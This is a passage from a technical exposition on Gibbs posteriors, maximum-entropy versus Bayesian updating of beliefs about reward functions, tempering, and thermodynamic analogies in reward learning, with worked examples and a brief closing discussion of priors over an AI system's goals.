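The maximum-entropy derivations so far concerned behaviour or the outputs of a trained policy, apart from a remark about priors in Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 paper. Where a distribution over reward functions contained an exponential, the exponential came from Bayes' rule or an assumed likelihood. An observer can also apply the maximum-entropy principle directly to the reward parameters. The calculation is short, and statisticians worked it out for other purposes, but they still disagree about what the result means.

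### From a fixed expected loss to the Gibbs posterior

Let p(θ) be a prior over reward parameters, and let L(θ) be a loss that measures how badly θ fits the observed behaviour. Among all distributions q with a given expected loss,

Σ q(θ) L(θ) = c

the task is to find the one with the smallest relative entropy from p. With a Lagrange multiplier λ on the constraint, the usual calculation gives

q\*(θ) = p(θ) exp(−λL(θ)) / Z

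This is a Gibbs posterior, with the prior as the base measure, the loss as the energy and λ as the inverse temperature. It also solves the unconstrained problem of minimising the relative entropy of q from p plus λ times the expected loss. The proof is the same as for the best policy under a penalty.

If the loss is −ln p(D | θ) and λ = 1, then exp(−λL) is the likelihood, Z is p(D), and q\* is the posterior from Bayes' rule. Arnold Zellner published a similar construction in 1988, in terms of the information that passes from prior to posterior.

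*A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) extends the idea to cases where nobody can write down a likelihood. Suppose four annotators rate how much better the park is than the main road, and their ratings are 1, 1, 2 and 9. An observer who wants to estimate the median can use the sum of absolute errors as the loss. This loss is 9 at the median, θ = 1.5, and 11.5 at the mean, θ = 3.25. With equal priors and λ = 1, the Gibbs posterior favours 1.5 over 3.25 by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12 to 1, without any assumption about how ratings are distributed.

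Their argument requires updates to be coherent, meaning that updating on one observation and then another must give the same result as updating once on the sum of the two losses. They prove that the penalty for moving away from the prior must then be relative entropy, and conclude that the Gibbs posterior is a valid update of beliefs.

### Beliefs or decision rules?

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, dispute that conclusion. They prove that a Gibbs posterior agrees with Bayes' rule under some likelihood only if λL equals the corresponding negative log-likelihood plus a term that depends only on the data. One of their examples is the loss Σ y²/(2σ²) for an unknown standard deviation σ. This loss omits the n ln σ term in the normal distribution's negative log-likelihood, so it keeps falling as σ grows.

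The posterior printed in Ramachandran and Amir's paper fails in the same way. In the one-step example, it gives choice A the weight exp(r_A) and choice B the weight exp(r_B). Multiplying each weight by a factor that depends only on the choice cannot make the two weights sum to one for all rewards.

McAlinn and Takanashi also offer a shorter test, in which they sum exp(−λL) over all the data that could have occurred and check whether the total is the same for every θ. A constant total guarantees a likelihood. They also state the converse, which is too strong because a term in the loss that depends only on the data can make the total vary without changing the posterior.

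When the loss fails the test, they call the result a "decision posterior", a rule for picking θ at random that trades off expected loss against distance from a default. Minimising expected loss alone would put all the probability on the best θ, so the spread comes entirely from the penalty on distance from the default. On this reading, the 12 to 1 in the ratings example is a ratio of weights, not betting odds on which value is right.

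The coherence condition holds for every λ, so it does not settle the matter in favour of Bissiri and colleagues. With λ = 2, the ratio is about 150 to 1 and the updates are just as coherent. Z also cannot be used as evidence for one family of reward functions over another, because adding 1 to every loss divides Z by exp(λ) but leaves the Gibbs posterior unchanged.

### Three choices out of five

Suppose a person chooses between A and B five times and takes A three times. Let d be the reward of A minus the reward of B, and suppose d is 1, 0 or −1, with equal prior probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the person takes A with probability 0.73, 0.50 or 0.27, respectively.

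The likelihood of the observed sequence is 0.0283 for d = 1, 0.0313 for d = 0 and 0.0104 for d = −1. Bayes' rule therefore gives posterior probabilities of about 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15.

An observer using maximum entropy might require the choice probability, averaged over q, to equal the observed frequency of 0.6. The distribution closest to the prior that satisfies this constraint is proportional to exp(3.03 × choice probability), which gives 0.57, 0.28 and 0.14. This is a Boltzmann form over reward functions derived by maximising entropy, but it ranks d = 1 above d = 0, whereas Bayes' rule ranks d = 0 higher.

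The two methods diverge further as data accumulate. If the person takes A 300 times out of 500, Bayes' rule puts over 99.9 percent on d = 0, because 0.50 is a better match than 0.73 for a frequency of 0.6. The maximum-entropy answer is still 0.57, 0.28 and 0.14, since the constraint includes the frequency but not the number of trials. If the person takes A four times out of five, there is no maximum-entropy answer, because the constraint requires a mean choice probability of 0.8 and no distribution over these three values has a mean above 0.73. Bayes' rule gives 0.69, 0.28 and 0.03.

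The first derivation fixed the expected loss instead of the mean choice probability. With the negative log-likelihood as the loss, the answer depends on the value required:

| Required expected loss | λ | Probabilities of d = 1, 0, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.87 | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 3.80 | 0.28 | 0.36, 0.37, 0.27 |
| 3.67 | 1 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 |
| 3.60 | 1.62 | 0.42, 0.50, 0.08 |

The third row reproduces Bayes' rule, but the five choices give no reason to pick 3.67. To get that number, one has to compute the Bayes posterior first and average the loss over it. This is the same circularity as in the first section, where an energy computed from the probabilities gave those probabilities back.

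### The dispute over maximum entropy and conditioning

John Shore and Rodney Johnson gave the best-known defence of minimising relative entropy in 1980. They set four requirements for a rule that revises a distribution when new information fixes some expected values. The rule must give a unique answer, and the answer must not depend on the choice of coordinates. Given separate information about independent systems, the rule must give the same result whether the systems are treated separately or together. The same must hold for separate information about non-overlapping sets of possibilities. They proved that minimising relative entropy is the only such rule that satisfies all four.

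McAlinn and Takanashi make a more recent, related argument. They consider a broad class of penalties called f-divergences and require the penalty to add up across independent problems. The chi-square divergence, for instance, fails because it gives D₁ + D₂ + D₁D₂ for two problems, and the last term couples them even though they are independent. They claim that only relative entropy meets this requirement, but the relative entropy of the prior from q, the reverse of the usual one, also does. Minimising it together with λ times the expected loss gives p(θ) / (λL(θ) + μ), where the constant μ makes the probabilities add to one. Additivity alone therefore does not guarantee an exponential, although the coherence condition of Bissiri and colleagues excludes this alternative.

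These results cover how an observer should satisfy a constraint, but not how to derive one from data. The axioms don't address the step from "A won 60 percent of the trials" to "the mean choice probability under q is 0.6", which Jos Uffink criticised in 1996. In 1995 he had argued that Shore and Johnson's requirement about independent systems is stronger than needed for consistency, and that a weaker version allows a family of rules.

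Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony had found a different problem in 1971, which the example above also shows. The prior gives d = 0 a probability of 1/3, and so does maximum entropy if the required mean is 0.5. At any other required mean, the maximum-entropy probability of d = 0 is lower. An observer who plans to follow the rule therefore knows in advance that the probability of d = 0 can only stay the same or fall. That cannot happen to an observer who conditions on evidence, because their prior is the average of the posteriors they might reach. The two policies agree only if the observer was certain from the start that the mean would be 0.5.

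A defender can answer that "the mean is 0.6" is a constraint on beliefs, not an event with a prior probability, so there is nothing to average over. This removes the contradiction, but the observed frequency is an event, and the observer still has to explain why it should become a constraint.

Shalizi, in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, credits Teddy Seidenfeld with demonstrating that maximum entropy inherits the problems of the principle of insufficient reason and conflicts with Bayesian inference. Shalizi's own objection is that a physicist knows a few totals for an enormous number of particles, while a statistician has every observation and could constrain the entire observed distribution, in which case maximum entropy would just return that distribution. Constraining only an average assumes that the average contains everything relevant. In the example, the ratio of A choices to trials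 is not sufficient without the number of trials.

Shalizi also explains that the method works when one draws a very large sample from a uniform distribution and keeps it only if certain averages have the required values. The sample will then almost certainly be close to the maximum-entropy distribution. For example, suppose d differs between people, with the three values equally common, and a large random group of people each make many choices. If an observer learns only that the group took A 60 percent of the time, the best estimate is that the three values of d occur in the group in proportions of about 0.57, 0.28 and 0.14, with d = 1 the most common. These proportions describe a group, whereas a reward posterior concerns one unknown value of d.

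#### When the data are the constraint

Adom Giffin and Ariel Caticha replied to critics in 2007 that relative-entropy updating contains Bayes' rule as a special case. They start from a joint distribution over d and the data. In the example, this distribution assigns a probability to every combination of d and a count of A choices from 0 to 5. The observer then requires the count to be 3 with probability one and finds the closest joint distribution that satisfies this. That distribution gives zero probability to every combination with a different count and keeps the proportions of the rest, as Bayes' rule does.

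The blog post *Thermodynamics as Approximate Bayesian Inference* makes the contrast with a simple case. Someone who sees that the sky is blue should not merely lower the probability that it is green but reduce it to zero. A constraint on an expected value leaves probability on outcomes that the observer knows did not happen. If the expected count must be 3, but the count itself may vary, the example gives yet another answer:

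| Constraint | Probabilities of d = 1, 0, −1 after 3 of 5 | After 300 of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| The count is exactly as observed (Bayes' rule) | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |
| The expected count is as observed | 0.44, 0.33, 0.24 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 |
| The mean choice probability is 0.6 | 0.57, 0.28, 0.14 | 0.57, 0.28, 0.14 |

Constraining the mean and the mean square is enough to close the gap. A count with a mean of 3 and a mean square of 9 has no variance, so it must be 3. The post suggests also constraining the mean of the cube and higher powers, until there are as many constraints as there are possible values, but this is unnecessary.

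Shalizi rejects the claim that maximum entropy always agrees with Bayesian updating, and the table supports his objection. Giffin and Caticha's result is also correct, because it concerns only the first row. For reward learning, their result provides a second derivation of Bayes' rule, but it does not help justify the Boltzmann choice rule, which the observer already assumed when writing down the joint distribution.

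### Maximum-entropy priors and the reference measure

A more modest use of the principle is to choose only the prior by maximum entropy and then update on the data with Bayes' rule, as Jaynes did with the impurity atom in the crystal. The difficulty with this approach is choosing the reference measure.

Suppose an observer knows only that a reward r lies between 0 and 1. The maximum-entropy distribution over r is uniform, so the probability that r exceeds 0.5 is 0.5. A second observer knows the same thing but maximizes entropy over r², which also lies between 0 and 1, so r² is uniform instead. Since r exceeds 0.5 exactly when r² exceeds 0.25, the second observer's probability that r exceeds 0.5 is 0.75.

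Relative entropy avoids the inconsistency only if both observers start from the same base measure, which has to be chosen separately. In 1968, Jaynes proposed deriving this measure from symmetries. Swapping the labels A and B should make no difference, so the prior on d should be symmetric around zero, but this does not determine its width. A uniform prior on d between −5 and 5 gives a probability of 0.2 that d lies between −1 and 1, while a uniform prior on the probability of choosing A gives 0.46.

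With many parameters, a prior that is broad for each one can be very narrow for their average. If 100 states have independent rewards, each uniform between 0 and 1, the average reward lies between 0.44 and 0.56 with probability about 0.96. An observer who had no idea whether the environment was mostly good or mostly bad would not be this confident about the average.

#### Priors over utility functions

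People sometimes use the maximum-entropy principle to guess the goals of an unknown agent, such as a future AI system. If they know nothing about its utility function, they spread probability evenly over all possible ones. Few of these functions favour human survival, so they conclude that the agent's goals probably don't either.

This method would have failed badly for humans. Someone who had never met a human and used such a prior would have predicted, with great confidence, that humans do not want to survive. The process that gave humans their values did not sample evenly from all possible utility functions, and there is no reason to think that neural network training does either. Networks could not generalise from examples without a built-in bias toward some hypotheses.

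When a maximum-entropy prior makes all the rewards independent, evidence about one situation cannot correct the prior for another. If a learner's comparisons involve only ten of 100 states, the other 90 keep exactly the distribution they started with, as the weight on lava did in inverse reward design. To learn anything about those 90, the learner needs a prior in which similar states tend to have similar rewards. Maximum entropy can produce one, such as Ramachandran and Amir's Ising prior, but only from constraints on the correlations between rewards, and the learner must already know those correlations.

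#### Uncertainty about morality

An AI system could treat moral theories in much the same way. It would hold a wide distribution over accounts of what is good, rather than one fixed account. When it encountered a new moral argument or experience, it would move to the closest distribution consistent with the constraints from that evidence. This would keep the system from becoming more certain than its evidence warrants. Entropy here is part of the rule for revising beliefs and has no moral value in itself.

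However, it is hard to say what constraint a moral argument imposes. Suppose that theories forbidding deception have a total probability of 0.6, and that an argument persuades the system's overseers to raise this to 0.9. Minimising relative entropy multiplies the probability of each of these theories by 1.5 and that of every other theory by 0.25. This is a sensible way to make the change, but the overseers chose the 0.9, and anyone who can influence which constraints the system accepts can lead it to almost any conclusion.

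The result also depends on the reference measure. Listing one of three equally probable theories as ten nearly identical versions raises its total share from 33 to 83 percent if every entry gets equal weight. The system would also need a common scale for the theories' values, because otherwise the theory with the largest numbers would dominate every average.

A wide distribution over moral theories does not guarantee a tolerant policy, because a system that maximises expected value over all the theories might still settle on one extreme outcome. To prevent this, its designers would need separate restrictions on irreversible actions and on the concentration of power. Those restrictions, which maximum entropy does not supply, would provide most of the protection.

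### Choosing λ

λ is 1 for a likelihood that the observer believes, but the observer has to choose it for any other loss. If the four annotators had recorded their ratings in tenths, as 10, 10, 20 and 90, every absolute error would be ten times as large. With λ still 1, the Gibbs posterior would favour the median over the mean by e^25, or about 70 billion to 1, even though nobody's opinion had changed. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) therefore argues that λ must be calibrated against the prior for the posterior to keep its meaning as a probability.

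One of the two calibration methods that McAlinn and Takanashi name is the loss-likelihood bootstrap, which Lyddon and colleagues published in 2019. It refits θ many times with random weights on the observations, measures how much the best value varies, and picks the λ that gives the Gibbs posterior a similar spread. If the loss is half the squared error and the ratings have a variance of 4, this gives λ = 1/4, the same as a normal likelihood with that variance. If the same ratings are expressed in tenths, their variance is 400 and λ falls to 1/400, so λ times the loss stays the same.

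Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen's 2017 method goes through the observations in order. For each candidate λ, it computes the posterior from the observations so far and the log loss on the next observation, averaged over that posterior. It then selects the λ with the smallest total loss.

Another option is to treat λ as unknown. Huerta and Motamed (2026), in *Symmetrized Sinkhorn-Gibbs Inference for Oscillatory Inverse Problems*, infer it jointly with the parameters of a physical model, for instance from seismic signals. For a positive loss, exp(−λL) increases as λ falls to zero, whatever the value of θ. So unless there is a normaliser that depends on λ, only the prior on λ can keep the estimate from shrinking to zero.

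Many authors fix λ. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (Kinjo, 2026) sets it to 1 by default in a method that looks for the smallest change to an input that would alter a model's output. Kinjo prefers a fixed weight to a constraint on the loss partly because there may be no solution that satisfies the constraint exactly, as was the case for the observer who saw A chosen four times out of five.

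#### Tempering a likelihood that is wrong

A λ below 1 can also be useful when the observer has a likelihood but does not fully trust it. After 300 choices of A in 500, Bayes' rule put almost all the probability on d = 0. The value that best explains a frequency of 0.6 is d = 0.41, which was not one of the candidates. With λ = 0.1, the probabilities of d = 1, 0 and −1 become 0.27, 0.73 and 0.00, which better reflects a value between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.01, the 500 choices count as five, and the posterior is again 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15.

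The clearest case for tempering is repeated information. If the 500 records were five choices, each copied a hundred times, λ = 0.01 would be exactly right. When the model is wrong in some other way, there is usually no such simple argument for a particular λ.

Tempering the posterior with λ differs from lowering the rationality coefficient β, although both parameters are inverse temperatures. Halving β changes the choice rule, so that a person with d = 1 takes A with probability 0.62 instead of 0.73. The 300 choices of A then favour d = 1 over d = 0 by almost 14,000 to 1, which reverses the earlier conclusion. Changing λ makes the posterior wider or narrower, but with equal priors it never changes which value of d is most probable.

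For the same reason, tempering cannot repair a biased model. In the example with two groups of annotators who wanted different things, 4,000 comparisons made the learner nearly certain that answer A had the higher reward, although B was better on average. With λ = 0.01, the learner would be less overconfident but would still favor A, with a probability of about 0.82. A model that allowed for two groups would address the mistake itself.

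### Gibbs posteriors in recent work on rewards and policies

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study behaviour in which the reward varies between occasions, as dopamine signals do in animals. They want the expert to do better than the learner across the whole distribution of total reward, not just on average. The expert's distribution dominates the learner's if the expert is at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given threshold. Their loss measures how far this condition fails. Suppose the expert always earns 1, and the learner earns 0 or 1.5 with equal probability. The expert has the higher mean, but the learner has a 0.5 probability of exceeding any threshold between 1 and 1.5, while the expert has none. The loss is this difference in probability multiplied by the length of the interval, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

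Wu and colleagues call this loss an energy and define the likelihood of the demonstrations as proportional to exp(−loss). They then fit a distribution over rewards by minimising the expected loss plus the relative entropy from a prior. This is the Gibbs objective with λ = 1. The likelihood has an implicit normaliser that generally depends on the reward function. The objective omits it, so the result is not Bayes' rule for a stated likelihood.

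Wu and colleagues describe the energy as calibrated, but it is measured in units of reward. If all rewards in the small example were ten times as large, the loss would be 2.5 and its weight would fall from 0.78 to 0.08. The loss also compares two distributions and does not grow with the number of demonstrations, so more data alone would not narrow the fitted distribution. That is reasonable for a reward that varies, but not for uncertainty about a fixed reward function, which data should reduce. They draw this distinction when comparing their method with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, but their derivation starts from a posterior over rewards.

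As written, the objective can also have a trivial solution. If the prior assigns the same reward distribution to every action in every state, keeping the prior makes the relative entropy zero. The expert and the learner also have identical distributions of total reward over episodes of equal length, so the loss is zero too. The 2007 formula had a similar problem with reward functions that are high everywhere. Wu and colleagues report that their method recovered meaningful reward distributions on synthetic tasks and neuroscience data, so the training procedure presumably avoids this solution.

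*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) defines a Gibbs posterior over the parameters of a policy, with the reward function fixed. The loss is the regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return, estimated from n trajectories. The paper adopts the principle that probability is proportional to exp(−cost) from work on the relation between control and prediction, and does not derive the exponential from a constraint.

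Their theory predicts that the posterior first favours simple policies with high regret and later jumps to complex policies with low regret. Ignoring smaller terms, the jump occurs when the number of trajectories, n, is large enough that n/ln n equals the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret. If these differences are 10 and 0.1, the jump comes after about 650 trajectories. Doubling all the rewards doubles the difference in regret and brings the jump forward to about 280, so the inverse temperature matters here too. The coherence condition of Bissiri and colleagues holds for any positive inverse temperature, as the ratings example showed, although Elliott and colleagues remark that it determines the form with a value of 1.

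They tested the prediction by training a network to guide a mouse to cheese on a small grid. The regret fell in sudden steps, and an estimate of the policy's complexity rose at the same moments. In the final stage of every run, the estimate gradually declined, although the policy hardly changed. They trained the network with ordinary gradient methods, not by sampling policies from the Gibbs posterior, and the precise relationship between such training and the posterior is still an open problem.

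## Whether the energy and temperature are physical

In a Gibbs posterior, the loss corresponds to energy and λ to inverse temperature. Energy and temperature are both measurable in a gas, so a gas provides tests that can also be applied to a distribution over reward functions.

### Energy and temperature in a gas

In a tall column of nitrogen at a uniform 300 kelvin (27 °C), a molecule of mass m at height h has gravitational energy mgh, where g is the strength of gravity. The inverse temperature is 1/(kT), where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Under the Boltzmann form, the density at height h is exp(−mgh/kT) times the density at the bottom. At 9 kilometres this factor is 0.37.

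The energy in this formula is conserved. A falling molecule gains as much kinetic energy as it loses in potential energy, and a collision moves energy from one molecule to another without changing the total. Bodies in contact also exchange energy until they reach a common temperature, so two identical metal blocks at 300 and 400 kelvin end up at about 350. Both quantities can be measured without knowing the distribution: mgh can be calculated from the molecule's mass and an altimeter reading, and T can be read from a thermometer. Measuring the density at 9 kilometres could then show that the predicted ratio of 0.37 was wrong.

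### Why chaotic motion produces the distribution

In his essay on maximum-entropy distributions, johnswentworth asks why the Boltzmann distribution appears in measurements of real gases, when a probability usually describes somebody's uncertainty. He answers that in a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow quickly, so an observer with slightly imprecise knowledge soon cannot predict even roughly where the molecules are or how fast they move. The observer can still predict the total energy, because it stays constant. The observer's uncertainty therefore grows until the entropy is as large as the known energy allows.

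This argument has a gap, because the energy of an isolated gas is fixed exactly, whereas the Boltzmann distribution fixes only its average. johnswentworth replies that the difference hardly matters in a large system, where the total is a sum over many nearly independent regions. Under the Boltzmann distribution, the total energy of a gas of single atoms has a standard deviation of 8 percent of its mean with 100 atoms, and less than one part in 100 billion with 10²² atoms. A commenter, dr_s, adds that constraining the average is right for a system that exchanges energy with a large heat bath. The argument is still incomplete. The independence of the regions requires chaos to destroy information between distant parts of the system, and johnswentworth lists how this happens as an open problem.

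If the argument is right, observers with very different initial beliefs will end up making nearly the same predictions. The laws of motion also supply a base measure, because they preserve volume in the space of positions and momenta (Liouville's theorem).

### The same tests for a reward posterior

The energy of a reward function R in a posterior is a loss minus the logarithm of the prior. This energy is not conserved. In the walking example, "quiet" has an energy of 1.18 after one walk through the park, and "speed" has 2.85. A second walk through the park raises these to 1.66 and 5.00 without anything else losing energy. The person's reward function also stays the same throughout, so no system moves between "quiet" and "speed" as a molecule moves between heights.

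Some software does simulate such motion. In Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, for example, an imaginary particle's total energy stays nearly constant between random changes of momentum. That energy is a number in a program, and the computer's electricity use does not meaningfully depend on it.

Reward posteriors also do not move towards a common temperature, as physical systems in thermal contact do. Two learners with λ = 1 and λ = 0.1 can run on the same computer and pool all their data without either λ moving towards the other. The same is true of the rationality coefficient β. In a comment on johnswentworth's essay, davidad notes that some physical systems have negative temperatures and behave as if they had extremely high energy. Such a system gives up energy to any ordinary body that touches it. A walker with β = −0.83, who prefers the worse routes, has no such effect on a companion with β =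 0.83.

Only some of these quantities can be measured independently. A modeller can write down a loss before seeing any data, and can estimate β from tasks with known rewards. But the log-prior is computed from the probabilities it is supposed to explain, and the modeller chooses λ or tunes it as a learning rate rather than measuring it. The scale of the rewards, which trades off against β, has no standard unit like the joule.

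The energy also depends on how the reward is parameterized, because the same belief has a different density over r² than over r. The laws of motion give positions and momenta a preferred base measure, but reward parameters have no such laws.

Observers of a gas can come to agree because the gas's motion makes their initial knowledge useless, whereas learners of a reward function can come to agree because they gain evidence. When evidence is missing, as for the weight on lava in inverse reward design, learners with different priors will disagree indefinitely.

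### Ortega and Braun's price of information

A person who makes choices is a physical system, and this gives the thermodynamic vocabulary a better claim to be literal. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, began by deriving a conversion between utility and probability. They require utility to be a real number that depends only on an event's probability, rises with it, and adds up when events occur together. If n independent events each have probability p, all of them occur with probability pⁿ, and their joint utility must be n times that of one event, apart from a constant. The only increasing function that satisfies this is

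utility = α × ln(probability) + constant

Minus the utility is then an energy and α is a temperature. Any behaviour can be described this way. For the walker who takes the best route with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1, the axioms give the best route a utility 2.08α higher than the others and make the others equal, even if the walker's rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The axioms assume that whatever is more probable is more desirable, and they translate probabilities into utilities in the same way that a logarithm turns any positive distribution into a Boltzmann form.

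Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, added a physical argument. If a single gas molecule is in a box at temperature T, slowly pushing it into a fraction p of the volume takes work of −kT ln p. Confining it to half the box at 300 kelvin takes 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules and fixes one bit of information, namely which half contains the molecule. They argue that any decision-maker must change its physical state to process information, and that this change therefore takes work of the same logarithmic form.

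In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012), they derive the cost from axioms and put it into a choice problem. The decision-maker starts from default probabilities p₀ and chooses new probabilities p that maximise

Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/p₀(x))

where U is the utility gain. This is a free energy with its sign reversed. The solution is p₀ exp(βU)/Z, the same formula as for the best policy under a penalty. The second sum measures information in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats), and 1/β is the price of a nat in units of utility.

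For the three routes under "quiet", let the default be equal probabilities and β = 0.83. A walker who keeps the default gets an average reward of 1 with no penalty. Always choosing the park gets a reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of 1.32 for departing from the default, leaving 0.68. The Boltzmann probabilities of 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62 give an average reward of 1.5 and a penalty of 0.24, leaving 1.26, the highest value possible for this β.

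#### Does anyone pay this price?

That calculation is correct for an agent whose effort is proportional to relative entropy. Whether a real person's effort follows that rule is an empirical question, which we can't settle by calculating the work done on an ideal molecule. Ortega and Braun say that setting a coin, a door or a train to a chosen position also fixes information, but takes more effort than setting the molecule. They allow any measure of effort, including dollars and time. The parameter β therefore sets how much effort a given amount of information takes on a particular device, and 1/β need not be the temperature of anything.

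The physical minimum is also far too small to explain why the walker mistakenly takes the main road on one walk in eight. The Boltzmann choice uses 0.20 nats, which requires at least 8 × 10⁻²² joules at body temperature. A human brain uses roughly 20 joules every second.

In their 2012 paper, Ortega and Braun give β a second meaning, the number of options a person considers. Suppose the walker thinks of two routes at random, possibly the same one twice, and takes the better. The probabilities are then 0.11, 0.33 and 0.56. The Boltzmann rule with the same average reward gives similar probabilities of 0.14, 0.28 and 0.58. Ortega and Braun prove that the difference between sampling and the Boltzmann rule shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. But with many samples, both rules choose the best option almost every time, so the proof is of little use for describing people who consider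 only a few options. Ortega and Braun leave it to future work to relate their costs to the time and memory that an algorithm needs.

Later work sometimes treats the cost as settled. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) calls relative entropy a "logical and fundamentally grounded measure" of the cost of acquiring information. Gottwald and Braun (2020) are more careful in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, where they distinguish mechanistic models, in which the optimisation represents the agent's reasoning process, from "as if" models, which only describe the resulting behaviour. They also write that free energies outside physics share the name mainly because the formulas look alike.

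Even if people did make this trade-off, β would describe their choices and belong in the likelihood. The learner's posterior over reward functions would still have a separate energy, which involves no such trade-off.

### The work needed to change a posterior

The molecule in the box does give a way to put joules on a change of belief. In the example with three choices of A out of five, a learner began with equal probabilities for d = 1, 0 and −1 and ended with 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. The relative entropy of the new distribution from the old is

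Σ q ln(q/p) = 0.089 nats

computed before rounding. Suppose the learner stores this belief in a physical system with three states of equal energy, so that the system is in each state with the stated probability. At 300 kelvin, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the least average work that can bring about the change is 0.089 × kT, or about 3.7 × 10⁻²² joules. Only an infinitely slow process without friction could achieve this.

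The energy required depends on the probabilities, not on what the hypotheses describe. With the same probabilities, it would be the same for three hypotheses about a die, or for three reward functions with all their rewards multiplied by a thousand. Reaching complete certainty takes 1.10 nats, or 4.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules, even if the learner is certain of the wrong hypothesis.

An ordinary computer instead stores the probabilities 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 as strings of bits. Under Landauer's principle, erasing a random bit takes at least kT ln 2 of work, so clearing one 64-bit number takes at least 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and real computers use far more. Even this lower bound is about 500 times the minimum for the change of belief.

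### Free energy as a measure of evidence

Much of the thermodynamic vocabulary is useful even though it describes nothing physical. Under Bayes' rule, the normaliser Z is the probability of the data under the whole model, which statisticians call the evidence. The negative logarithm of Z is the free energy.

For the three choices of A out of five, Z is 0.0233 and the free energy is 3.76. A rival model in which the person always guesses gives the same data a probability of 0.0313 and a free energy of 3.47. The data therefore favour guessing, by a factor of 1.34. The free energy also splits into two parts:

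3.76 = 3.67 + 0.09

The first part is the average loss under the posterior, and the second is the relative entropy of the posterior from the prior. A model does well if it fits the data without requiring a large change from the prior. Variational inference uses the same sum as its objective because the exact posterior minimizes it over all distributions.

*Information-Theoretic Free Energy as Emotion Potential* (2020) calls the free energies of physics, statistics and neuroscience mathematically equivalent, though different in approach and philosophy. The equivalence covers only the formula. In physics, a difference in free energy limits the work that a system at constant temperature can do, but the difference of 0.29 between the two models above does not correspond to any physical work.

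#### Phases of a posterior

Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, extend the vocabulary much further. They study how to find a computer program from examples of its inputs and outputs, using singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameters give the same predictions. Their dictionary matches each statistical quantity with one from physics:

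| Statistics | Physics |
|---|---|
| One setting of the parameters | Microstate |
| Loss minus the scaled log-prior | Hamiltonian (the energy function) |
| Tempered posterior | Boltzmann distribution |
| Normaliser | Partition function |
| Group of parameters around a local minimum of the free energy | Phase |

For n examples and β = 1, the free energy of a phase is approximately

n × (average loss) + c × ln n

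where c measures complexity and is known as the real log canonical threshold. The first term grows faster, so a short, inaccurate program can have the lower free energy at first and lose to a longer, more accurate one as examples accumulate. Clift and colleagues compare this with a phase transition such as freezing. It is also the calculation behind the jump at about 650 trajectories in the theory of Elliott and colleagues.

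The dictionary also suggests a way to measure c. In samples from tempered posteriors at suitable temperatures, the average total loss rises by about c per unit of temperature. Similarly, each direction in which a gas atom can move adds k/2 to its average energy per kelvin. In a model where every parameter has a distinct effect, each parameter adds 1/2 to c. Clift and colleagues sampled programs that had to detect the letter A in a string. With 30 parameters, c would be 15 if each had a distinct effect, but their estimates lay between 3.2 and 8.1. The analogy helped them obtain these estimates, which they describe as rough.

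The correspondence with physics is imperfect because the energy function contains the log-prior divided by β. A program's energy therefore changes with the temperature, unlike the energy of a molecule at a given height. Moving the prior into the base measure removes this dependence.

Clift and colleagues also remark that any program stored in a real magnetic memory is a phase of that memory, since the magnetic state fluctuates constantly while the stored code stays the same. This phase is physical, but its free energy comes from the magnetic material, so a good program and a useless one of the same length can be equally stable in storage.

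### Fit to data and physical value

Information can also be used to extract energy. If someone knows which half of a box contains a molecule, they can insert a piston in the empty half and let the molecule push it back, which yields up to kT ln 2 of work. Sudo (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Learning*, uses this to define the physical value of a memory as the work a device can extract in future tasks by reading the memory, beyond the most it could extract without it.

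Sudo proves that a memory can record more about the world without gaining any such value. In his example, a device will face one of two tasks with equal probability. Each task lets it extract work from one random bit, and the memory already contains a copy of the bit for the first task. The memory is therefore worth (kT ln 2)/2, or 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. The device then copies n more bits from its surroundings, but neither task lets it use them. This adds n bits of information to the memory but no value. If a third task gave access to those bits and all three tasks were equally likely, each copied bit would be worth (kT ln 2)/3.

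So even the physical value of information depends on future tasks, and a good fit to past data does not guarantee that value. Sudo limits his theorems to devices constructed for the purpose and claims only that learning systems may show a corresponding structure. He defines value as an amount of work, so it cannot replace the reward. For example, knowing that Alice dislikes lava may matter a great deal to her but yield no extractable work.

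### Alignment as a contest between energy and entropy

Some writers on AI alignment describe training as a contest between entropy and energy. Entropy favours the goals most common among all possible minds, while energy, which comes from training, favours goals that produce the behaviour developers want. On this view, pessimists expect entropy to win and optimists expect energy to.

If training drew a sample from a Bayesian posterior, describing it in terms of energy and temperature would be correct, but would only rename the prior odds and the likelihood ratio. The conclusion depends entirely on those two numbers, which the new terms do not supply. Suppose the prior odds of good goals are one in a million, and good goals fit the training data better by 20 nats. The posterior odds are then 10⁻⁶ × e²⁰, or about 485 to 1 in favour. If good goals fit better by only 10 nats, the posterior odds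 are about 45 to 1 against.

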